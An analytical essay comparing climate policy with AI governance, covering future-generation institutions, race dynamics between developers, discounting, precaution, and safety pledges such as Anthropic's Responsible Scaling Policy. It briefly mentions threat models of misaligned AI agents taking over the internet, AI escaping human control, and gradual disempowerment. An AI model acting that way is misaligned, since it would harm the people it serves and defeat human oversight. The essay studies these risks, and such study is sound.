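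The commissioner could, within months, press a Welsh council to think harder before it lets an AI system decide who receives care. That might help prevent dependence on AI from slowly growing. But the act covers public bodies in Wales, so the commissioner has no authority over a company training a model in California.

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. The government sends parliament a report on the future once every four-year term, and the committee replies. The committee also studies new technologies, and it started paying attention to AI well before most legislatures did. In 2021 it questioned GPT-3, an early language model, as it would an expert witness.

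The committee's strength is educating politicians, some of whom later become ministers. But it does not usually handle bills and cannot block them. Demos Helsinki notes that even Finland, which many regard as a pioneer, still struggles with short-term pressures and a lack of forecasting skills. A committee like this could help a parliament recognise a danger early, but others would have to act on the warning.

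Stronger bodies have not always lasted. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 that could comment on bills and demand information from the government, but did not renew it after 2006. Hungary created an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then downgraded the post to deputy ombudsman a few years later. Because current politicians can abolish the bodies that limit them, these bodies are vulnerable to the same time inconsistency they are supposed to correct.

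### Asking people to speak for the future

One proposed remedy is to appoint someone to speak for people who are not yet born. Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment in Japan, published in 2017. Groups of three played one after another, and each group chose how much money to take. The greedier option gave a group 3,600 yen instead of 2,700 but reduced what the next group could take by 900 yen. Without a representative for later groups, 28 per cent of groups chose the smaller amount, compared with 60 per cent when one member had that job.

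The stakes in the laboratory were small, and a real advocate for the future would face well-funded lobbyists. But the method has also worked outside the laboratory. In the town of Yahaba, some residents discussed local policy as if they were living in 2060, and residents supported higher water charges to replace old pipes. A government could organise a similar discussion about AI within a few months, before any of the bodies above could begin work.

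Extinction is a strange subject for such a discussion, because anyone who imagines living in 2060 assumes that humanity survived. The organisers would have to ask participants to speak for people who might never exist. The method is better suited to lock-in and gradual loss of influence, which people would be alive to regret. Participants might also disagree about how fast to develop AI, because some imagined citizens of 2060 would be grateful for early cures.

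### A regulator with a duty to the future

Hale proposes a "ministry for the future", a name he borrows from a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson, that would be insulated from short-term pressure. Sprinz and Tørstad describe a similar proposal to give experts a long-term goal and let them pursue it independently, as many countries do with central banks. A central bank has a fairly clear target for inflation and can change interest rates in a day. Governments have been much less willing to delegate climate policy, and even the EU has never created an independent climate regulator.

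AI safety has no target as simple as an inflation rate, but a regulator with evaluators inside the companies could detect a problem and respond within days. The bodies created for future generations mostly lack that power. The regulator in the American bills would have no special duty to people who can't vote, though Congress could add one. Such a duty would make little difference to decisions about an imminent catastrophe, which also threatens people alive today. It could matter more when a system seemed safe and profitable for ten years but might leave later people unable to govern themselves.

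Such a regulator would need protection from electoral pressure while remaining accountable. Hale concedes that a ministry for the future might sometimes sacrifice present people unwisely, make bad forecasts or defend its own position when it ought to change. A fixed term for the regulator's head and a public explanation of each major decision would help with both independence and accountability. The draft SAFE AI Act gives the power to block a release to the Commerce Secretary, whom a president can dismiss at any time.

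## Rivalry between states and companies

Even a government that cared about the distant future might let its AI companies hurry if it expected a rival country to overtake them. Many people in the industry explain the lack of restraint this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI development may soon have to slow down, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals. If that is the whole explanation, the conflict is between people alive at the same time, as in Gardiner's global storm, and need not involve later generations.

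### Free-riding and fear of losing

Climate damage adds up from billions of sources. A country that emits 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide causes about 2 per cent of the resulting warming, so if it refuses to join a treaty, the others can still prevent most of the harm. A single AI developer, by contrast, could cause a catastrophe. Suppose five companies are able to build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is only 59 per cent, and restraint by four might prevent nothing. However, the heads of five companies can negotiate with each other directly, which billions of emitters can't do.

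The motives differ too. A country that avoids cutting its emissions is free-riding, because it saves money and still benefits from other countries' cuts, so it would be glad if they cut more. An AI developer that stops while others continue gives up its lead, and if the developer is a country, it might end up under the winner's military or economic power. By comparison, a country that cut its emissions alone in the earlier two-country example lost only 1 unit. The fear of acting alone is probably stronger in AI, but so is the common interest in safety, since a catastrophe would also harm the winner.

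### When shared danger makes restraint stable

The balance between these two pressures depends on the size of the shared loss. In a simple example, two equally matched developers each value winning safely at 100 and losing at 0. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 10 per cent chance. If both race, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 15 per cent. The table gives one developer's average result for three sizes of loss.

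| What the developers do | Catastrophe costs it 100 | Catastrophe costs it 600 | Catastrophe costs it 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 80 | 30 | −10 |
| It holds back, its rival races | −10 | −60 | −100 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −47.5 | −107.5 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 100, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. At 600, neither gains by breaking an agreement the other is keeping, because racing alone brings 30 and mutual restraint brings 50. But a developer that expects its rival to race will race too, so the outcome depends on trust. At 1,000, each does better by holding back whatever the other does. Mutual restraint becomes stable at a loss of 400, and mutual racing stops being stable at 850. If the loser of a safe race still gained 40, perhaps from new medicines,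 these thresholds would fall to 200 and 470.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model of two states. They find that racing is most tempting when the states are almost level, since cutting a few corners could then decide who wins. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other races because that is its only chance of catching up. They think the room for a stable moratorium is currently limited but is growing as people take the danger more seriously.

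Companies might restrain themselves even if they cared only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The disaster would end both firms' profits. If its yearly risk while they race is a constant *λ*, both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing when

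*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both race. If racing would make profits grow by 20 per cent a year and safety progresses at half the maximum speed, pacing is better for both firms once the risk exceeds about 10 per cent a year. Either firm may still break an agreement to pace, because it would also gain at its rival's expense.

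Fudenberg and Koh find that low risk leads to racing, high risk leads to pacing, and intermediate risk can lead to either. Firms that give more weight to future profits are more likely to pace themselves, so short-termism makes the race worse. Secrecy also makes it worse, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a greater shared catastrophe deters nobody and widens a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy AI even though they expect to lose from it on average. The payoff table can show how danger might stop affecting the decision if the risk is changed to 10 per cent whether one developer races or both do. A developer that expected its rival to race could not then reduce the risk by holding back, so it might as well try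 to win.

One side's restraint probably makes everyone safer if haste makes each developer careless, but it may not if a single reckless competitor is enough to cause a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the prize for winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A country that races because it expects its rival to race may therefore start a race that would not otherwise have happened.

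### Known and unknown danger points

People in these models know the odds they face. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know where the danger begins. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Students could announce their intentions before buying, but these weren't binding.

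When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which was somewhere between €10 and €20 instead of exactly €15, made no significant difference. But when the target was a random number between 100 and 200, all 20 groups lost, and 16 of them had bought so few chips that they were certain to lose.

The students' incentives explain the difference. If nine members buy 15 chips each towards a known target of 150, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. If they know only that the target is between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The buyer spends €1 on the chip and gains 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 that every chip pays each member. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so each student would prefer that someone else buy it.

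Uncertainty can ruin cooperation suddenly. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested, with 500 students, the prediction that a €1 chip is worth buying only if the range of possible targets is no wider than €15/€0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

| Chips needed | Groups that bought enough to be certain of safety | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
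|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 game still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, but every group in the 140 to 160 game suffered it.

AI developers are in a worse position than the students who faced the widest range, because nobody has agreed how capable a system would have to be before people could lose control of it, or even what range of answers is plausible. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players didn't know the odds of each possible target. Players cooperated more when some of them showed early that they were willing to contribute, which is a modest argument for a company or country to go first.

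If the potential loss were much larger, people could have reason to cooperate even without knowing exactly where the danger begins. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, buying a €1 chip would be worthwhile as long as the range of possible targets was no wider than about 158 chips, so cooperation could be stable with a target between 100 and 200. People who believe that AI could kill them may therefore cooperate despite the uncertainty, unless restraint would also require them to give up far more. The experiments also suggest that governments needn't agree on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be, and would gain more from narrowing down when the danger begins.

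### Other explanations of climate inaction

Barrett and Dannenberg treat each country as a single player deciding how much to contribute. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the main conflict over climate policy is about who pays for it, and that much of this conflict happens inside countries. A carbon tax hurts coal owners and miners and helps wind turbine makers, so policy depends on which side is stronger. After reviewing data, archives and interviews with elites, Aklin and Mildenberger concluded that the evidence for free-riding is weak given the theory's influence.

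Part of the argument, as Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) summarise it in *Comment*, is that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would match one another's policies and would do nothing without a formal agreement to limit it. But some simple models of free-riding predict neither. In the earlier two-country example, cutting emissions cost a country 3 and brought it 2 whatever its neighbour did, so it had no reason to match its neighbour. If better technology lowered the cost to 1, the country would cut emissions without a treaty. Some countries do act alone, so free-riding doesn't prevent all action, but it may still keep countries from doing enough.

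Commenting on Gardiner's *We Never Had Paris*, Shahar and Schmidtz (2026) find his analysis convincing but object to the image of a perfect storm, which suggests freak conditions. In their view, global diplomacy normally fails at problems this difficult. Leaders win applause for promises that their successors have to keep, and enforcement is weak even for the most solemn agreements. The United Nations Charter forbids invasions, for instance, but Russia invaded Ukraine.

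Shahar and Schmidtz put more hope in local experiments and new technology. They point out that extreme poverty fell from over 43 per cent of the world's population in 1972 to under 10 per cent today, mostly without a global plan. Even the successful Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, depended on substitutes that American companies had developed.

Fritsch argues that Gardiner's explanation leaves out what he calls "economic corruption". Companies invest where profits are highest, so they may choose oil and gas even when renewable electricity is cheaper to produce. Governments hesitate to stop them because they rely on business for taxes and jobs, and because a company that dislikes a proposed rule can threaten to move abroad. Fritsch suggests that new political institutions may not be enough without social control of energy resources and infrastructure.

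Gardiner replied that his analysis is a necessary and central part of the explanation, but that he never meant it to be sufficient. He stopped describing perfect moral storms as unusual some time ago and now expects such problems to become common, often in weaker forms that involve only some of the storms. He names AI as a plausible case. He doubts that uncoordinated local action can protect future people, because the incentives to protect them are especially weak when a problem is both global and intergenerational.

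Gardiner replies to Fritsch that he already counts markets among the institutions that fail. He warns against focusing on capitalism, because the Soviet states also had a poor environmental record and governments own many powerful fossil-fuel companies. A revolution could replace the economic system and still leave people just as free to pass burdens on to later generations.

This is a good reply, but the flexibility of Gardiner's account makes it hard to test. It can work through any economic system, covers partial storms, and leaves room for other causes. To show that it explains something about AI, one would need to find conduct that rivalry among people alive today doesn't explain equally well.

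### Which explanation fits AI

Rivalry explains much of what AI companies have done this year. Axios reports that the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each company let independent evaluators work inside it, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, but the limits would require joint action. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea of pacing.

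These statements suggest that the companies see themselves in the middle column of the payoff table, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. But the statements are weak evidence, since company leaders could support joint limits because they mean it or because they expect such limits never to come. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, students who faced an uncertain danger point also pledged generously, then bought about half as many chips as they had pledged.

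Amodei's reasons fit the rivalry explanation better than Gardiner's intergenerational storm. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, which would harm the people now building AI along with everyone else. He also thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, so people alive today could expect to benefit from their own restraint.

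Restraint between countries looks harder to achieve. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June that the United States and China would agree on arms control for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

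Anthropic has also argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian regimes in AI, which gives China little reason to trust an American proposal to slow down. Some Americans and Europeans distrust the proposal because they think it would help China, an objection Leavy (2026) makes in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may build some trust, but it can't show either country what the other is training in secret.

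The explanations Gardiner's critics offer also apply to AI. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A slowdown could therefore cost many people money even if every foreign rival joined it, as Aklin and Mildenberger's account of domestic conflict would predict. Fritsch's point about profit fits the companies well but the contest between Washington and Beijing less well, because two governments that owned all their AI companies could still race each other for military power.

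Amodei (2026) gives a reason for continuing AI development that doesn't depend on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called a halt undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he expects great benefits in medicine and science. People alive today would receive many of those benefits, so they might hurry even if there were only one developer.

Gardiner's account needs to be tested on a developer without rivals. Suppose such a developer can launch a system quickly, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, or wait until the system is safe. A safe launch is worth 100 now but only 80 after the wait. If the people who decide would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, launching quickly has an average value of −10, compared with 80 for waiting, so they will wait.

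But suppose the catastrophe is a lasting loss of control that mostly harms people not yet born. In the earlier example, where control is lost twenty years from now, people alive today would live through only about 5 per cent of the years affected. If the developer counts only that share, the loss it considers falls from 1,000 to 50. Launching quickly is then worth 85, so the developer hurries even without a rival.

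The same neglect of future generations makes an ordinary race harder to stop. If two developers both count the full loss of 1,000, both hold back. If each counts only 50 because it ignores later generations, they are in a prisoner's dilemma again. Models of an AI race usually take the size of the loss as given, but the size depends on whose losses the players count. Gardiner made much the same complaint about climate models that assume governments look after their future citizens.

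Rivalry therefore better explains why people now alive might fail to prevent a sudden catastrophe they all fear. It explains less about slow harms. The United States and China could sign a treaty to end the race to superintelligence, verify it perfectly, and still let AI systems take over more and more decisions at home, because the people who signed the treaty would enjoy the savings.

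## Which climate policy ideas carry over to AI, and which mislead

People who want governments to act on AI often borrow ideas from climate policy, which has dealt with delayed harms and reluctant governments since the 1980s. These ideas depend on assumptions about how quickly the harm arrives, who suffers it and what people must give up to prevent it. Some of the assumptions fit AI, but others could make a serious danger look trivial.

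### Discounting

Many economists derive the discount rate from the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is the rate at which people count well-being for less simply because it comes later, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *δ* is 1 per cent, *η* is 1.5 and *g* is 2 per cent, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and a loss of 100 in fifty years counts as about 14 today. Most of the reduction comes from growth. People in fifty years would be about 2.7 times as rich, so losing a given sum would hurt them less than it would hurt those who pay for prevention now.

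Climate economists disagree sharply about the discount rate. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2016) contrasts William Nordhaus's figure of about 6 per cent with the 1.25 per cent in the Stern Review, a report for the British government. Nordhaus's figure is a market interest rate, which reflects how much people value the future when they save, while Stern's is an estimate of how much they ought to value it. A loss of 100 units a century from now counts as a loss of 0.3 units today at Nordhaus's rate and 29 at Stern's.

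Some economists think AI might greatly speed up growth, which could widen the disagreement. At 10 per cent growth a year, the same *δ* and *η* give a discount rate of 16 per cent.

| Growth per year | Discount rate | Loss of 100 in 5 years | Loss of 100 in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95 | 61 |
| 2% | 4% | 82 | 14 |
| 10% | 16% | 48 | 0.06 |

Someone who expected the economy to grow by 10 per cent a year would see almost no reason to prevent damage fifty years away, whether from AI or from climate change. For harm five years away, assuming 10 per cent growth instead of 2 per cent changes the value of preventing it by less than a factor of two. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, whose estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

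The growth term also depends on the assumption that people will keep getting richer whether or not the harm occurs. This is usually reasonable for moderate climate change, since most forecasts show later generations better off even on a hotter planet. But an AI catastrophe could end that growth. If it made consumption fall by 5 per cent a year, the discount rate would be −6.5 per cent, and a further loss of 100 in five years would count as about 140 today.

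The rule doesn't fit extinction, because it values small losses of income. After fifty years of 10 per cent growth, people would be 117 times as rich, so losing a few thousand dollars would matter little to them, but their deaths would matter no less. Discounting by *δ* alone would count a hundred deaths fifty years from now as 61.

When the harm is slow, economists could also put the wrong growth rate into the discounting rule. The rule should use the growth in consumption of the people who suffer the harm, which may be far below the growth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which the economy could boom while most people lost their share of it. If those people's consumption didn't grow, a loss of 100 in fifty years would count as 61 today instead of 0.06.

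Some economists, including Stern, base *δ* mainly on the yearly chance that humanity will die out, since money spent protecting people who never exist is wasted. On this view, a high risk of AI catastrophe is a reason to spend less on sea walls for 2150, but not a reason to discount the AI catastrophe itself.

### Precaution

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. For the climate, the cautious course is fairly obvious. People who burn less coal give up some cheap energy but can get energy in other ways.

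In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner drew on the philosopher John Rawls to examine when this kind of caution is rational. He argued that people should choose the course with the least bad worst outcome when they can't assign reliable probabilities, the alternatives could end unacceptably, and they care little about any gains beyond what the cautious course guarantees.

Nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and extinction is unacceptable. But Gardiner's last condition requires that people care little about the gains they give up by being cautious, and many people care a great deal about what AI might bring. The condition might hold for a healthy 25-year-old, but not for a patient who will die without a new treatment. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, observes that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer,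 so the case for restraint is much harder to make for AI.

The case for caution is that mistakes with AI could be permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. A catastrophe would also destroy the benefits of AI, which slowing down would mostly postpone.

Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, adds that the burden of proof should fall on those who say everything is fine, although he invests in AI companies and expects enormous benefits in healthcare. He also says that researchers have no reliable way to verify that a highly capable system is aligned. If so, no developer could currently meet a strict burden of proof, and demanding it would amount to a ban. A regulator could instead ask for strong evidence, such as a safety case that outsiders have tried to refute.

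However, people who die during a delay miss the benefits it postpones. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A one-year pause would then result in about 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If one counts only people now alive, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be about 0.075 points. Many researchers put the total risk far above either figure, but whether a one-year pause would reduce it by that much depends on how people used the year.

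Climate policy could mislead people about the burden of AI safety measures. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT appeared, notes that rebuilding the world's energy system costs trillions of dollars and that the cost of AI safety measures would be trivial by comparison. That is true of spending, but it leaves out the benefits people forgo if those measures slow AI down. The essay also says that slow permits and lawsuits now hurt the climate because they mostly hold up wind farms and other green projects, while obstacles to AI development probably help safety.

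Some precautions avoid the choice between fast and slow. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how climate campaigners once treated adaptation, such as flood defences, as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness", though he later changed his mind. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, who want society to adapt to advanced AI because preventing dangerous uses becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Hospitals that can run without their computers would be safer under almost any forecast, but adaptation is much less useful against a system that could kill everyone.

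### Borrowing so that nobody makes a sacrifice

Broome and Foley think the world could control climate change without any generation making a sacrifice. They explain this with two islands. Smog from factories on Windward Island blows over Leeward Island, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back to pay for cleaner air. If the Windward Islanders also float gifts downwind, they can cut the smog and keep some of the gifts to make up for the loss. Without the gifts, cutting the smog would require a sacrifice from them.

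The present generation also leaves its successors useful things, such as roads, cities and unused resources. Suppose cutting emissions costs the present generation 2 units and saves its successors 3. If it also invests 2.5 units less in building for them and spends that on itself, both generations end up 0.5 units better off, ignoring any return the investment would have earned.

To do this in a market economy, Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank that would sell bonds lasting up to 300 years. Investors who bought the bonds would cut back on other investments, starting with the least profitable. The bank would spend the money on wind farms and insulation, and on compensating people who lose from a carbon price, including owners of fossil fuels. Carbon taxes and national revenues would pay the interest. Broome and Foley add that the bank wouldn't literally borrow from the future,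 because later governments would repay people alive at the time, and later generations would lose only by inheriting fewer roads and buildings.

Broome and Foley don't regard the arrangement as just, because a polluter who stops only when the victims pay has still wronged them. They accept that a sacrifice by the present generation would produce a better outcome, but doubt that governments will ever agree to one. Arrhenius, in *A World Climate Bank*, a response to the proposal, objects that the usual economic idea of inefficiency applies only when the same people exist either way, and climate policy may change who exists. He also asks why a new bank is needed, since rich governments could buy out fossil-fuel owners themselves and could get a lower price by threatening nationalisation.

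The proposal's most basic assumption is that someone will be left to repay, which would be false if AI caused extinction. At a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that anyone will be alive when a 300-year bond falls due. Shorter loans would be less affected. For example, an investor who saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years might want about one percentage point more in yearly interest.

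If the danger is close, the living also have less need to borrow from later generations. They would be protecting themselves, so a government could reasonably tax them for it. They would still struggle to agree on who pays, and borrowing wouldn't settle that.

Compensation works worst when the conflict is over how fast to develop AI. If a government delayed advanced AI by ten years to make later people safer, some patients would die waiting for treatments, and money raised through bonds could not compensate them. The government could still help some of these patients by borrowing to fund ordinary medical research.

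The idea carries over better to slow harms that leave people alive and solvent. A government could borrow to keep training doctors and engineers who can work without AI, and its successors would repay the debt in return for being less dependent on AI. If AI had made them much richer, they could easily afford it. But a government that wanted to pay companies to develop AI more slowly would have to spend an enormous amount. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Arrhenius's point about threats would also apply, since a government that can regulate a company needn't pay it the full market price to stop.

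### Pledges, from Paris to the AI companies

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate plan and should make each new plan more ambitious than the last. Every five years the parties review their collective progress. Supporters expected a "race to the top", in which countries would compete for green markets and be embarrassed to fall behind. They also valued the agreement's broad coverage. The first Paris plans covered more than 90 per cent of the world's emissions, while the countries with binding targets under the earlier Kyoto Protocol produced only about 30 per cent.

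Gardiner argues that the Paris Agreement was never equipped to succeed. Countries choose their own targets and use different baseline years, which makes the targets hard to compare. Late in the talks, negotiators replaced "shall" with the legally weaker "should" in a clause on what developed countries must do. The compliance process has to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the five-yearly review covers only the world's collective progress, so it can't be used to shame individual countries. A country can leave without penalty, as the United States has done twice.

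Gardiner thinks even the usual measure of success favours the present generation. When analysts say that pledges put the world on track for 2.7°C, they may mean only a 50 per cent chance of staying below that level. For a 90 per cent chance, the level is 3.6°C. He calls agreements like this "shadow solutions", which serve the limited concerns of those in power while leaders present them as victories for future generations.

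The United Nations judges the Paris Agreement more favourably. Its 2023 review credited the agreement with driving action and reported that projected warming for 2100 had fallen from 3.0–3.2°C in 2015 to 2.4–2.6°C in 2022. Gardiner replies that countries may have pledged what they expected to do anyway. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. A stronger defence is that governments might have refused to join anything stricter, since the United States withdrew from Kyoto, which had binding targets. This defends signing the agreement, but it doesn't answer Gardiner's charge that leaders presented it as a solution.

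AI companies have made similar promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic also hoped the policy would encourage a "race to the top", and to some extent this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later passed laws or codes that draw on them.

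On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally. In explaining version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

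The company also cited competition, saying that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become "less safe" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

The ambiguity of the thresholds helps explain why they didn't persuade other companies or governments. Ambiguity is a weaker reason for dropping a pause, because uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason for more caution. Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards when in doubt. The competitive argument is serious, but every developer can make it, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

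The new policy replaces many hard commitments with public goals, which makes it resemble the Paris Agreement more closely than the old one did.

| | Paris Agreement | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the targets | Each country | The company, which also commits to matching rivals' safety efforts |
| Who judges progress | The parties together, for the whole world | The company, with outside reviewers of its risk reports in some cases |
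| Penalty for falling short | None | None in the policy itself |

Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, much more often than countries review their climate plans. Some governments now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so the law backs part of what began as a voluntary promise. AI has no international equivalent of the Paris Agreement.

In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about AI that improves itself while promoting this ability to investors, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to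 pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about pausing is accurate, and it matters because people may have joined or trusted Anthropic partly because of that promise. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges doesn't fit the February change well, since the company announced the change and gave its reasons. Whether the decision was reckless depends on whether a pause by Anthropic would have slowed the whole industry or only let competitors take the lead, and nobody has tested this.

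Other companies have retreated too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. The index gives xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety. The Paris rules discourage this kind of public comparison. But Mistral told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index's method penalises companies that release their models openly.

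AI companies' safety commitments have some value, though Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider them worthless. Anthropic's policy led it to build stronger safeguards against biological weapons, and OpenAI stopped training twice this year. But the history of these commitments supports one of Gardiner's points about Paris, that governments could improve their reputations just by signing and would face the real sacrifices only when they had to act. A promise to pause similarly demanded little of AI companies in 2023, when the most dangerous models were several generations away, and demanded more as those models got closer.

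Rivalry explains this without any conflict between generations, so a better pledge would have to address companies' fear of acting alone. A company could promise to pause if its main rivals did the same and allowed inspections. In June, Anthropic called for the industry to have the option to slow down together, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Climate policy shows how such conditions can become excuses. India made its Paris pledge conditional on substantial foreign aid and estimated that its plans would require at least $2.5 trillion, which rich countries were never likely to provide. An AI company could similarly set conditions it knew its rivals would refuse.

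### Scientific panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN created in 1988, reviews published research and doesn't make policy. Governments approve its summaries line by line, so they can't easily dismiss the findings later. The process is slow, and the panel completed its latest full assessment in March 2023, more than eight years after the previous one.

AI already has two rough equivalents. The first is the International AI Safety Report, which is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and draws on experts from more than 30 countries. It began after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. That edition identifies AI agents as a major focus and notes their limits in automating complex tasks, according to Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*.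 The second is a 40-member scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel must report every year and is supposed to inform governments without recommending policies. Its first report was due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026.

Chatonsky wants something stronger: a new assessment perhaps every six months, shared tests, common definitions of dangerous abilities, and protection for researchers who report problems. A faster cycle would help. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI models can complete would have grown almost sevenfold in the ten months since the second safety report appeared, and it would roughly triple even in six months.

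The danger from AI is also harder to measure than climate change. Climate scientists can measure temperature and carbon dioxide for themselves, whereas AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their own unreleased models. Scientists also agree on how to measure warming, but not on how to measure the danger of a model. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A panel with access to the companies' systems could do more useful work than one that only reviewed papers. If it reduced uncertainty about where the danger begins, it might also make cooperation easier, as less uncertainty did for the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

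Better science wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Gardiner complains that nobody in the climate process has to decide whether a 50 or 90 per cent chance of avoiding dangerous warming is enough, although this is an ethical question that affects everyone born later. An AI panel could estimate the chance that a system would escape human control, but someone else would have to decide whether a 1 per cent chance was too high.

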